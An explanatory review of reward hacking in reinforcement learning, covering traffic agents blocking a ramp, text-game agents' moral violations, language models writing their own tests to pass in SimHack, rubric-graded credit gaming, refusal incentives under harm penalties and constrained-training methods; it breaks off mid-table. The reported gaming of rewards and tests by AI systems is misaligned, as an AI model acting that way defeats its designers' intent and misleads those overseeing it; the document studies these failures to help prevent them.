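In one traffic task, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was based on average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp.

Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the two merge and everyone then drives at 80 km/h, the average speed is 80 km/h. If the two stay stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 100 km/h, the average is 90 km/h, so the proxy is an eighth higher even though two cars never arrive.

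The other failures were less stark. When the pandemic proxy left out political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before infections had clearly risen. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but early measures may be unpopular. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but gave more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Many designers would prefer the healthier patient, so whether this counts as a failure depends on which reward is treated as the true one.

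### The reward stayed the same

Pan and colleagues kept each reward fixed and varied how good a policy the learner could find. Their experiments therefore did not test what happens when a designer changes a penalty. A new penalty weight can change which policy is optimal. In their experiments, blocking the ramp already earned more than merging when the small networks were merging, but those networks had not found the blocking policy or could not carry it out.

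*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, separates the two kinds of change in a small grid with pits. When falling into a pit earned 5 points, a poorly trained learner headed for the pits, although the optimal policy avoided them. When a pit earned 20 points, above the calculated threshold of 7.774, heading for the nearest pit was the optimal policy, and training found it with all ten seeds. The two learners behave alike, and the exercise's designers at first mistook the 5-point case for reward hacking. A more capable learner would avoid the pits in the first case but still seek them in the second, because doing so maximizes its reward.

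The truck example has a similar problem. One of its policies forces oncoming drivers onto the verge and is optimal at any crash penalty up to 10,000. A small network might never discover this policy, so with a penalty of 1,000 the car would wait behind the truck and the penalty would seem to work. A larger network could find the manoeuvre with the same penalty.

Whether a more capable learner is less predictable depends on what the designer bases predictions on. A more capable learner usually gets closer to the best possible return, so its behavior is easier to predict for anyone who can calculate the optimal policy. Designers of driving systems generally can't, so they rely on what earlier, weaker policies did, which becomes a worse guide as the learner improves.

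### Longer training, finer control and a pacifist plane

Network size is a rough measure of capability, since larger networks don't always learn better. Pan and colleagues therefore varied three other things. When they let the cars under the speed proxy control their movements more finely, the proxy return stayed about the same and the true return fell. When more testing for infection gave the pandemic policy better information, the proxy return was similar and the true return was slightly lower.

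The third was training time, which casts doubt on one of the cases the table lists as harmless. In Riverraid, the true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. A designer who had checked only network size, or had stopped training early, would have thought the penalty was large enough.

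The other Riverraid proxy is the closest of the nine to an ethical penalty. It rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. The score did not collapse, even though shooting enemies earns points. Larger networks flew better, shot less, survived much longer and collected points for the checkpoints they passed. The penalty mostly worked, and worked better as the learner improved. However, some agents exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running. They earned the survival reward without needing to shoot.

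### Why an early correlation does not protect

Checking early in training whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward can fail to reveal a bad proxy. For a given network, Pan and colleagues compared a policy from the first 1 per cent of training with the policy that scored highest on the proxy. They ran each for 30 episodes and calculated the correlation between proxy and true returns. The correlation was lower in the trained policy but usually still high, and it was negative only for traffic with the speed proxy. The true reward fell despite the high correlations.

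The reason is that this correlation compares a policy's better episodes with its worse ones, not one policy with another. Suppose an early policy scores between 40 and 60 in each episode, with the same score on both rewards. A later policy scores between 90 and 110 on the proxy and always 80 points less on the true reward. The correlation is perfect within each policy, yet the later policy averages 30 points less on the true reward.

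Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based their definition of reward hacking on a similar idea. They argue that designers imagine ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that tracks what they want under that behaviour. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive as they usually do. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by a base policy, such as a model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

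Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so we can learn almost nothing about a car that does from the correlation between proxy and true reward in their driving. Training on the proxy can lead the policy into such situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments, three adapted from Pan and colleagues. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone reduced the true return below the base policy's.

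### A penalty on unfamiliar situations

Their remedy is to penalise the policy for straying from the situations in which the correlation holds. It rests on an inequality that they prove for any policy that stays within situations and actions the base policy sometimes produces:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement in return over the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy. The last term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how much the two policies' occupancy measures differ. An occupancy measure is the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. The calculation squares the new policy's share for each combination, divides by the base policy's share, adds up the results and subtracts 1.

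For example, suppose human drivers spend 1 per cent of their time standing on the ramp and the new policy spends 50 per cent. If we distinguish only standing from moving, χ² is 0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99 − 1, or about 24. With r at 0.8, the proxy would have to improve by about three standard deviations before the inequality guaranteed any true gain. If the new policy spent only 2 per cent of its time standing on the ramp, χ² would be about 0.01, and an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would be enough.

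Training then maximises the proxy return minus a weight times √χ². This is also a penalty, but on unfamiliar conduct instead of harm. If the designer knows r, the theory suggests a value for the weight.

Chatbot developers already penalise a similar measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy's choice of actions and the old one's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that similar actions can still lead to very different situations. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. KL divergence also grows more slowly than √χ² as behaviour becomes stranger. If human drivers in the ramp example stood still for 0.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, √χ² would rise from 4.9 to 15.8, but the KL divergence would rise only from 1.6 to 2.8.

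The table gives the median true return over five seeds, using the best weight for each kind of penalty. Higher is better.

| Environment | Proxy alone | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
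| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in every environment. In traffic and glucose it also achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved over the base policy. In the pandemic task it achieved only about a ninth. (For the chatbot, the two kinds of distribution are equivalent, so only the measure of difference changed.)

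A designer would find these results hard to match, because choosing the best weight required knowing the true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the same objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They also found that the second network, which the occupancy penalty uses to estimate how unfamiliar each situation is, received too little training, so policies still entered situations that the base policy never did. Training this network for longer greatly reduced such visits. Their own method trains policies for the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. As expected, it did better than the occupancy penalty on that worst case, and it remained competitive on the actual true reward.

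Staying close to a base policy also requires a good base policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, removed that requirement by using the base policy only for comparison. Their method learns a correction to the proxy reward from judgments about which of two episodes is better. On four of the same tasks, it outperformed staying close to the base policy, though the judgments were simulated using the true reward. When they trained for longer on the repaired rewards, traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but glucose policies eventually got worse, so a reward repaired for one amount of training may fail with more.

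### Are the jumps real?

The blocked ramp itself is well established. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained on average speed alone, the median true return was 25 times worse than the base policy's, and returns varied little across the five seeds at that network size. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the same behaviour. However, these later studies reused the environments without repeating the sweep over network sizes. In the glucose task they also swapped the two rewards, making cost the proxy and health the goal. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the sweep.

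There is less evidence that the change is abrupt. Pan and colleagues list between 10 and 23 policies for each task on which they tested ways of detecting bad policies. If ten policies are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of sizes, each network is more than twice as large as the one before. A gradual change between two consecutive sizes would look like a jump.

Chance can produce the same pattern in language models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did poorly. The share of runs that did well rose fairly gradually with size, but results from a single seed could show either a smooth trend or a sudden breakthrough.

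The same could have happened on the ramp. Suppose the chance that a trained policy blocks the ramp rises steadily over four network sizes, from 20 per cent to 40, 60 and 80. With one run at each size, there is a 54 per cent chance of seeing a clean switch, where the smaller networks all merge and the larger ones all block.

Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold, a minimum model size at which the good group of runs suddenly appeared, well below the size at which most runs joined it. If reward hacking follows this pattern, a designer who trains one policy per size will probably notice the problem only at sizes where it is common, although some seeds would have shown it at much smaller sizes. The models in this study learned from examples rather than rewards, so the parallel is only suggestive.

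Policies can change abruptly within a single reinforcement learning run. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that policies trained on a simple task of moving towards a goal hardly changed for long periods between rapid switches to better strategies. Not every run went through every stage. A designer therefore can't assume that a policy that has long been stable will change only slightly with further training.

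Larger learners don't always do worse on the true reward, either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using a weak grading model to check the answers against a list of criteria. A separate reference panel of graders scored the larger models higher. All three models also gained credit that the panel considered undeserved, and its share grew at a comparable rate in each. There was no sign of a threshold, but three sizes spanning less than a fivefold range could easily miss one.

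In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) make the most direct attempt to forecast a larger learner's behavior from a smaller one's. They recorded 325 training runs in which language models solved programming problems that contained a loophole. In one version, a model could pass by writing its own test. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's answers exploit the loophole. Onset varied considerably between repeated runs with identical settings, and models that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach onset sooner.

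The typical timing of onset was nevertheless predictable. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast the median onset for a model with 4 billion under eight different training set-ups. The forecasts were off by 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of the larger model were off by 23.5 per cent, because five runs are too few to estimate such a variable quantity accurately.

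The small and large models faced the same problems and the same loophole, which the small ones had already learned to exploit. The blocked ramp would have been harder to forecast, because a simulator fitted only to small networks that merged would have had no examples of blocking.

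## Do ethical penalties do what they are meant to in games and language models?

Most of the penalties in the driving experiments were based on something a simulator can measure, such as a collision or the distance to a pedestrian. A simulator cannot measure lying, so a penalty for it has to be based on people's judgments or on a classifier trained on them. Text games were an early place to test such penalties because the player acts on written descriptions that people can also read and label.

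### A conscience for text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues used the output of a morality classifier to guide agents as they learned to play text games. In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. The player picks from a list of choices and earns points for reaching the game's goals. Labels show whether a choice involves any of thirteen kinds of violation, such as deception, stealing or killing, whether it makes other characters worse off, and how much power it gives the player.

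These labels reflect some moral judgments, such as counting white lies as deception. An agent's total is the number of scenes in which it commits a violation, so a white lie adds as much as a murder. A penalty could therefore lower the total by reducing murders or by reducing only white lies.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested the benchmark's own remedy, an "artificial conscience", on ten of the games. For each game they trained one agent on points alone and another with the conscience. Both agents estimate the value, Q, of every choice. The conscience is a language model that scores each choice for immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking. When a score passes a set threshold, the procedure uses

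adjusted value = Q − λ

where λ is the penalty weight for that kind of misconduct. Suppose stealing a key has a value of 5 and asking for it has a value of 4.5. With λ at 1, stealing drops to 4 and the agent asks. If stealing led by more than 1 point, the agent would still steal. Each scene has its own threshold, like each chance to overtake in the driving example.

If every choice in a scene is harmful, the conscience may lower all the values equally and leave the agent's choice unchanged. A penalty in the reward could still help, because training would also lower the values of the earlier choices that led to the scene. The conscience can't do this because it only adjusts values at the moment of choice.

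The table gives points as a percentage of those available. Violations are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The steered agents are explained below.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 |
| Trained with the conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered away from violations, weight 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Steered away from violations, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
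| Steered away from violations, weight 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| Steered away from violations, weight 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Steered towards violations, weight 0.2 | 19.3 | 108 |
| Steered towards violations, weight 0.8 | 14.4 | 110 |

The conscience penalty mostly worked as intended. Training on points alone produced 62 per cent more violations than random play, and adding the penalty removed about nine-tenths of that excess while lowering the score by 2 points. All ten kinds of violation that Mujtaba and colleagues tracked became less frequent. Non-physical harm, such as bullying, was still 24 per cent more frequent than in random play, while deception was slightly less frequent.

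However, the random agent also commits violations, some by chance and some because certain scenes require them to make progress. Results also varied widely between games. For the agent trained on points, killings averaged 162 with a standard deviation of 190, so a few games may account for much of the average. Each agent also played the same game it had trained on, so the results don't show whether its restraint would carry over to a new one.

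### Steering an agent after training

Retraining an agent takes hours, and another designer may want different values. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore tried leaving the points-trained agent as it was and adjusting its choices during play:

probability of a choice = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The classifier gives higher probabilities to choices that look free of a particular violation. The steering weight α ranges from 0, where the agent alone determines the choice, to 1, where the classifier alone does.

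Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering produces better conduct than the trained-in conscience. At a weight of 0.5, steering reduced total violations slightly further, from 106 to 100, but also reduced points from 27.7 to 15.6. At a weight of 0.2, it only matched the conscience on violations and still lost far more points. On these figures, a designer who cares about both violations and points would prefer the conscience.

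The last two rows of the table raise a more serious doubt. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered agents *towards* violations, to show that the method works in both directions. But with a weight of 0.2, total violations still fell from 162 to 108, almost as far as when the steering discouraged them. Something other than the classifier's moral judgments must therefore have caused nearly all of the drop seen when violations were discouraged. Most likely, any interference makes the agent play more like the random one, which scores fewer points and commits fewer violations. This effect cannot explain the conscience's result, because its agents still played well.

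Steering had a clearer effect on the violation it targeted. With a weight of 0.8, deception scored 71 when the classifier discouraged it and 159 when it encouraged it. However, each steered agent targeted only one violation, and the totals in the table are averages over these agents. No single agent achieved all the best individual scores. Agents that killed less also tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to fighting in a scene. A designer who penalised only killing would see killing fall but could miss the increase in deception.

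The classifiers were better at detecting violations than at avoiding false alarms. The one for killing caught 94 per cent of killings in games it had not trained on. But killings are rare, and its published scores imply that only about one in nine of the choices it flagged involved one. For unfairness, only about one in 75 flagged choices was a real violation. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because a false alarm in a game only makes the agent more cautious. But raising the penalty's weight to deter more killings also deters the eight in nine flagged choices that involve no killing. Changing the weight cannot correct this, because the error is in what the penalty measures.

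### Not pushing people off a bridge

A penalty can also measure an event perfectly and still leave out part of the duty behind it. For the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a small grid world in which an agent has to deliver a package across a river with a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent may also knock someone in by colliding with them on the bridge.

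The agent has a reasoning module that works out its duties and separate neural networks that carry them out. A program called the moral judge gives feedback on the agent's conduct in place of a person. In this program, the duty not to push people means staying off the bridge while anyone else is on it. But the reward for the network handling the bridge penalised only an actual push.

The network learned what the reward measured, so it blocked any step onto a square where somebody was standing but let the agent walk onto an occupied bridge. The judge flagged this as wrong, but its feedback went to the reasoning module, which had already identified the right duty. More such feedback could not have fixed the problem, because the mistake was in the reward. A heavier penalty for pushing would not have helped either, since the agent could avoid the penalty entirely while walking close behind someone.

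Whether the agent behaved badly depends on how predictable the people are. In the simulator they follow fixed rules, so an agent can learn exactly when a step is safe. A person on a real bridge may stop suddenly or turn around, and the judge's stricter rule allows for that.

Dargasz designed the reward for rescues more cautiously, giving it to the agent only when the last person is out of the water. Dargasz expects that rewarding each rescue instead would lead the agent to push people in and then rescue them. The experiments did not test this prediction, but it is well founded. If each rescue earns 1 point and a push loses nothing, an agent can earn 3 points by pushing three people off the bridge and rescuing them, much as the bicycle-riding agent earned points by riding in circles.

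Even the cautious version relies on the rescue network's training episodes ending once the agent has rescued everyone. If the task continued, the agent could clear the water of people, push somebody in, and collect the reward for clearing it again.

To avoid writing such rewards by hand, Dargasz proposes either learning them from human feedback, so that the people judging the agent also decide what fulfils a duty, or stating the duty in a logic that can express "always", "until" and "eventually" and deriving the reward from the formula. The formula should make loopholes less likely, but it may not match what the judges had in mind. Feedback should match their intent better, though it might discourage effective strategies that people don't recognise as good. Dargasz suggests starting from a formula and revising it through feedback, and leaves testing this to future work.

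### The right weight on the wrong layout

The same thesis contains one of the clearest successes of an ordinary weighted sum. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a single reward that added the moral terms to the delivery reward. He used a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to calculate the smallest moral weight at which the optimal policy always puts its duties first. That weight was 0.53 for an agent starting from the usual position and 3.56 for one that might start anywhere.

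The hardest case was an agent one step from its delivery point while people were drowning behind it. Delivery ends the episode, so the reward for turning back has to outweigh the immediately available reward for delivering. A designer who tested only the usual starting position could reasonably choose a weight of 1. With that weight, an optimal agent placed beside the delivery point would finish the delivery first.

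With a weight of 3.45, the trained agent completed all 1,000 test deliveries, rescued all 874 people who needed it and pushed nobody. The agent with the reasoning module pushed people in 44 of its 1,000 episodes, because its judge had trained it to always put rescue first. The weighted agent had learned that it could wait a step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also walked to the spot where someone was about to fall in and waited there.

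This skill was specific to one layout. Another agent, trained with a weight calculated for a map with a dangerous spot on the shore, rescued all 877 people who needed help. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot to the bridge, the agent rescued only 61 of 791. In a different pair of maps, a person stood permanently on the left bridge during training. When that person stood on the right bridge instead, an agent that had pushed nobody before pushed people in 195 of 1,000 episodes and completed only 477 deliveries.

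The new layouts required slightly different weights, but changing the weight alone would not have helped an agent that had finished training, because its learned behavior did not carry over. The reasoning agent failed in the same way until Dargasz retrained the relevant networks, even though its list of duties still applied. Dargasz points out that training on varied maps might have prevented these failures. Calculating the weight is a harder problem. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, the calculation had not finished after two hours.

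### Small changes in what a language model is rewarded for

Developers also train language models on combined rewards, such as one for helpful answers plus one for safe ones. Small penalties can work well in this kind of training. Xu describes a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of a word) by which the model's reasoning misses a requested length. A correct answer that misses by 100 tokens still scores 0.97, while a wrong answer of exactly the requested length scores 0. The penalty therefore mostly affects how correct answers rank against each other, and the trained models stayed close to the requested length without losing accuracy.

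Xu also tested how sensitive a large model is to its safety reward. The model learned from three kinds of prompt (safety, human values and general requests), with a separate network, called a reward model, scoring the answers to each kind. Xu trained two versions that differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, and their scores differed considerably on a range of safety and values benchmarks. Scores also changed considerably in a third version, which kept the original rewards but omitted about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal.

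These results fit Xu's theorems on ties between actions, but they also fit other explanations. Xu doesn't report how much the reward changed, so we can't compare that with how much conduct changed. Xu also doesn't report repeated runs with the same reward, so the differences between versions may be no larger than those between seeds.

The helpfulness and safety rewards can conflict on the 200 prompts, and even people disagree about the right answers. If these prompts did cause the shift, the problem came from what the rewards measured on them, not from the size of any penalty.

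### When saying almost nothing is safest

Penalties can also add up to a total that nobody chose. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a small language model with half a billion parameters to write social media posts about news articles. Its reward depended on how closely a post resembled past posts that had attracted likes, replies and reposts. Typical rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 points. To stop the model cheating, they introduced several penalties:

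| Fault | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Copying the prompt | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Posts too similar to one another | 0.1 |
| Repetition within a post | 0.15 to 0.2 |
| Suspicious patterns | 0.2 |
| Empty post | 0.2 |

Each penalty looks moderate beside a reward of 0.8, but together they could outweigh it. As a result, the model avoided inventive text. It repeated simple text instead, and eventually repeated the instructions its designers had put at the start of every prompt.

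Suppose an original post earns 0.5 points but has an even chance of triggering penalties worth 0.85. On average it is worth 0.075 points, less than a dull line that earns 0.1 and triggers no penalties. The penalties were meant to improve the posts, but they made it safer to write dull ones than to try to write good ones.

Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent to restore the balance. Their figures are inconsistent. They give 0.85 as the largest combined penalty when the model failed, but also as the largest after the repair, which they say reduced it from 2.8. They recommend keeping combined penalties below half of a typical reward, a rule that 0.85 would still break. They also rewrote the instructions that the model had been repeating, so the smaller penalties may not fully explain the improvement. The account is informal and concerns one very small model, but it identifies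 a problem with the combined size of penalties that no one would notice by checking each penalty separately.

An earlier run had collapsed for a related reason. The training method has the model write eight posts for the same article and compares each post's reward with the group's average. After about 100 steps, all eight posts were the same bare title and link. Every post then scored the average, so none was reinforced and the model stopped changing. With this method, a penalty that applies equally to all eight posts has no effect, however large it is. Krishnan and Evans therefore added the penalty for similar posts, but the model then began repeating phrases within a single post instead.

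The penalties in this case were for repetition, but safety penalties can create the same incentive. A model can avoid giving harmful answers by refusing every doubtful request. Suppose a harmless answer earns 1 point, a harmful one loses c points, and a refusal earns nothing. If q is the probability that answering would cause harm, the expected score for answering is (1 − q) − qc, so the model does better to refuse whenever q is above 1/(1 + c). With c at 4, it should refuse requests that are more than 20 per cent likely to be harmful. With c at 19, the limit is 5 per cent, and nearly 95 per cent of requests just above that limit are harmless. If the model refuses too often, c may be too high, or a classifier may be mistaking harmless answers for harmful ones. Lowering c in the second case would let through more harmful answers.

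### Moral rewards and hostile personas

Conduct learned from a moral reward sometimes carries over quite well to new situations. An and Du (*MoralReason*, 2025) trained language models to reason according to a chosen moral theory and tested them on dilemmas outside the training set. The score for agreement with duty-based ethics rose by 0.450, to 0.657, for the model trained on that theory. Training on utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their effects on well-being, also worked. Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, was harder to teach.

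These tests used new dilemmas, but no one tried to persuade the model to abandon its principles. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) added that pressure. The training task was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but either can gain in a single round by defecting while the other cooperates. The models received the game's payoffs plus a moral reward, which was either for the move itself or a score from 0 to 4 that a second language model gave to the reasoning behind the move. The score was a bonus, but one well below the usual score has much the same effect in training as a penalty.

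Singh then gave the models short stories, each with four possible actions rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, with higher scores for less ethical choices. In some tests the model also received a hostile persona, an instruction to adopt a character or viewpoint that dismisses morality. The main comparison used a 27-billion-parameter model, 205 stories and five seeds. In the trained versions shown here, personas also appeared in a quarter of the training episodes.

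| Training | Score without a persona | Average rise under five personas | Score as a named fictional character |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Moral reward for moves | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Moral reward for reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

The random reward made almost no difference, even though it covered the same range as the reasoning score and came with the same exposure to personas. Exposure to hostile personas in training was therefore not enough. In a smaller test with 30 stories, models trained without personas also resisted them much better after either moral reward, with rises of about 0.03 instead of 0.16. The effect of training on a simple game carried over to stories about medicine, corruption and loyalty, even under pressure.

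The improvement did not carry over equally to all personas. Generic role-play, which had appeared in training, lost nearly all its effect, but named fictional characters, which had not appeared in training, still raised the score to about four times its normal level. Results were also weaker for smaller models. A 9-billion-parameter model resisted most personas but failed completely against a fictional character, and the improvement in an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer was too small to distinguish from chance.

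The training also lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a separate test of judging whether acts were wrong or excuses reasonable, from 78 per cent to about 67. Singh checked that the answers themselves had changed, not just their format. The model chose better actions in the stories but became worse at judging other people's, so two designers who each used only one of the tests would have reached opposite conclusions about the training.

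A reward for reasoning also reinforces whatever text the judge scores highly. Singh notes that a model could learn to mention ethical theories by name without changing its choices, and nobody had checked this judge's scores against people's moral judgments. Penalising a model's visible reasoning instead can hide misconduct without ending it.

The effect of the reward for moves is harder to explain. Before any moral training, the large model already cooperated in more than 95 per cent of rounds, so a moral reward had little to correct. In the version trained with personas, only 10 of 3,040 responses qualified for the moral reward, yet the rise under hostile personas fell from 0.175 to 0.045. In the smaller test, a model trained on the game's payoffs alone showed almost no improvement, although its rewards must have been nearly identical to those that included the moral reward.

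Singh suggests that a few rare rewards pushed training in a consistent moral direction. Any equally rare reward might have done the same, but Singh did not test this. If Singh's explanation is right, a designer who judged this reward by its size and how often it applied would have wrongly expected it to do almost nothing.

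## Are limits on harm more predictable than penalties for it?

With a penalty weight, a designer decides how many points each unit of harm should lose and then finds out how much harm the policy does. With a cost limit, the designer decides how much harm is acceptable and leaves the weight to the training procedure. The problem becomes

maximise expected task return, subject to expected harm ≤ d,

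where d is the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, after the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.

Suppose the designer of the car behind the truck allows a crash probability of 0.005. Overtaking every time has a crash probability of 0.01, which is too high. Waiting every time has one of 0.001, which leaves most of the allowance unused. If the car overtakes on a fraction p of its drives and waits on the rest, it uses the whole allowance when

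0.01p + 0.001(1 − p) = 0.005,

so p = 4/9. The average return is then 4/9 × 10 + 5/9 × 7, or 8.33 points, the most that any mixture of the available policies can earn within the limit. As explained earlier, no fixed penalty can single out such a mixture.

| Crash limit | Best policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | always overtake | 10 |
| 0.006 | overtake on 5 drives in 9, otherwise wait | 8.67 |
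| 0.005 | overtake on 4 drives in 9, otherwise wait | 8.33 |
| 0.001 | always wait | 7 |
| 0.0005 | wait on half the drives, park on the rest | 3.5 |

The crash probability now follows the limit exactly, with no jumps. As the designer lowers the limit to 0.001, the return falls by a third of a point for each thousandth. Below 0.001, it falls at a rate of 7 points per thousandth. Expressed per unit of probability, these rates are the earlier penalty thresholds of 333 and 7,000. The designer can set the crash probability without knowing them, but still needs them to predict the return.

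Some designers will not want a car that decides at random whether to overtake. If the car has to behave the same way on every drive, its behavior again changes in jumps, at limits of 0.01, 0.006 and 0.001. But a limit from 0.006 up to 0.01 then makes cautious overtaking the best policy, which no penalty could do.

### How training finds the weight

Most methods work with an expression called the Lagrangian:

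expected task return − λ × (expected harm − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ (lambda) is a penalty weight that the procedure adjusts during training. As long as λ stays the same, λd is a constant, so the policy faces an ordinary weighted penalty. After each round of driving, the procedure changes the policy to raise the task return minus λ times the harm. It then changes the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + η × (measured harm − d), or zero if the result is negative

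Here η (eta) is the multiplier's learning rate.

Suppose the car always adopts the best policy for the current λ, the procedure measures harm exactly, and λ starts at zero. With η at 10,000, each round of overtaking exceeds the limit by 0.005 and raises λ by 50. After seven rounds λ is 350, which is above the threshold of 333, so the car waits. Waiting keeps harm 0.004 below the limit, so λ falls by 40 to 310 and the car overtakes again. From then on it overtakes in four rounds out of every nine, which is exactly the mixture the designer wanted.

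However, the policy in each round either always overtakes, with twice the permitted crash probability, or always waits, so no single round contains that mixture. The car gets whichever policy training stops on, unless the designer keeps several policies and picks one at random for each drive.

The learning rate affects both how soon the car first obeys and what it does afterwards.

| Learning rate η | Rounds before the car first stops overtaking | What it then alternates between | Average crash probability | Average return |
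|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 667 | overtaking and waiting | 0.005 | 8.33 |
| 10,000 | 7 | overtaking and waiting | 0.005 | 8.33 |
| 2,000,000 | 1 | overtaking and parking | 0.005 | 5 |

The averages cover the repeating pattern that follows the first stretch of overtaking. All three rates meet the limit on average, but the largest rate moves λ so far past both thresholds that the car parks every second round and loses two-fifths of the return.

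The entropy bonus described earlier can stop the alternation. If the car chooses between overtaking and waiting at a temperature of 1, it overtakes with probability 4/9 when λ is about 358. The multiplier can then settle at that value, and it settles there when the learning rate is 10,000.

### Late corrections

A neural network changes only slightly at each update, so real training doesn't flip between policies in a single round. It still oscillates, for a related reason that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in terms of control engineering in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Apart from its starting value, the multiplier is η times the sum of all past excesses over the limit. After many rounds of excess harm, it stays high even when the policy has become safe, and it falls only as later rounds below the limit cancel the earlier excesses.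 The policy may become far too cautious in the meantime, and once the multiplier has fallen, harm climbs past the limit again.

One established remedy, PID control, also reacts to the size of the present excess and to whether it is growing. Zhang and colleagues add a running estimate of the disturbances that affect harm. They also start the limit at the policy's initial level of harm and tighten it gradually. They tested all three updates on a simulated racing car that has to reach goals, with five seeds. Harm exceeded the limit for 80.9 per cent of training with the plain update, 72.3 per cent with PID and 47.1 per cent with their method. The standard deviations were around 20 percentage points.

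Their method has its own settings, which also affect how often the car exceeds the limit. When they set the strength of the reaction to the current excess at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the car was over the limit for 20, 33 and 70 per cent of training. Every setting beat the older updates, so they call the method robust, but a designer who picked one of these values in advance could not have predicted whether the car would break the limit occasionally or most of the time.

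*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows why jumping straight to the right multiplier for the current policy, instead of adjusting it in small steps, fails. The policy is trained to raise the Lagrangian, and the multiplier λ is updated to lower it. For a fixed policy with harm c and limit d, the only part of the Lagrangian that depends on λ is λ(d − c). This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at λ = 0 if c is below the limit and at the largest permitted λ if c is above it. With a maximum of 10,000, a car with a measured crash probability of 0.0049 would have no penalty at all, and one with 0.0051 would have a penalty large enough to make it park.

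Adding λ²/(2β) to that line, where β is positive, turns it into a curve with its lowest point at λ = β(c − d) when harm is above the limit. The multiplier then grows in proportion to the excess, but it stays zero until the policy breaks the limit. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second measure of harm, m, an average that gives more weight to the episodes that score best after the penalty. The penalty then starts when c + m exceeds d. If every episode is equally harmful, m equals c, so the penalty starts once c exceeds half the limit.

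They tested this on simulated walking robots that incur harm by moving too fast. They set a limit of 25 units of harm per episode and used five random seeds.

| Robot | Multiplier update | Training updates over the limit | Average change in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
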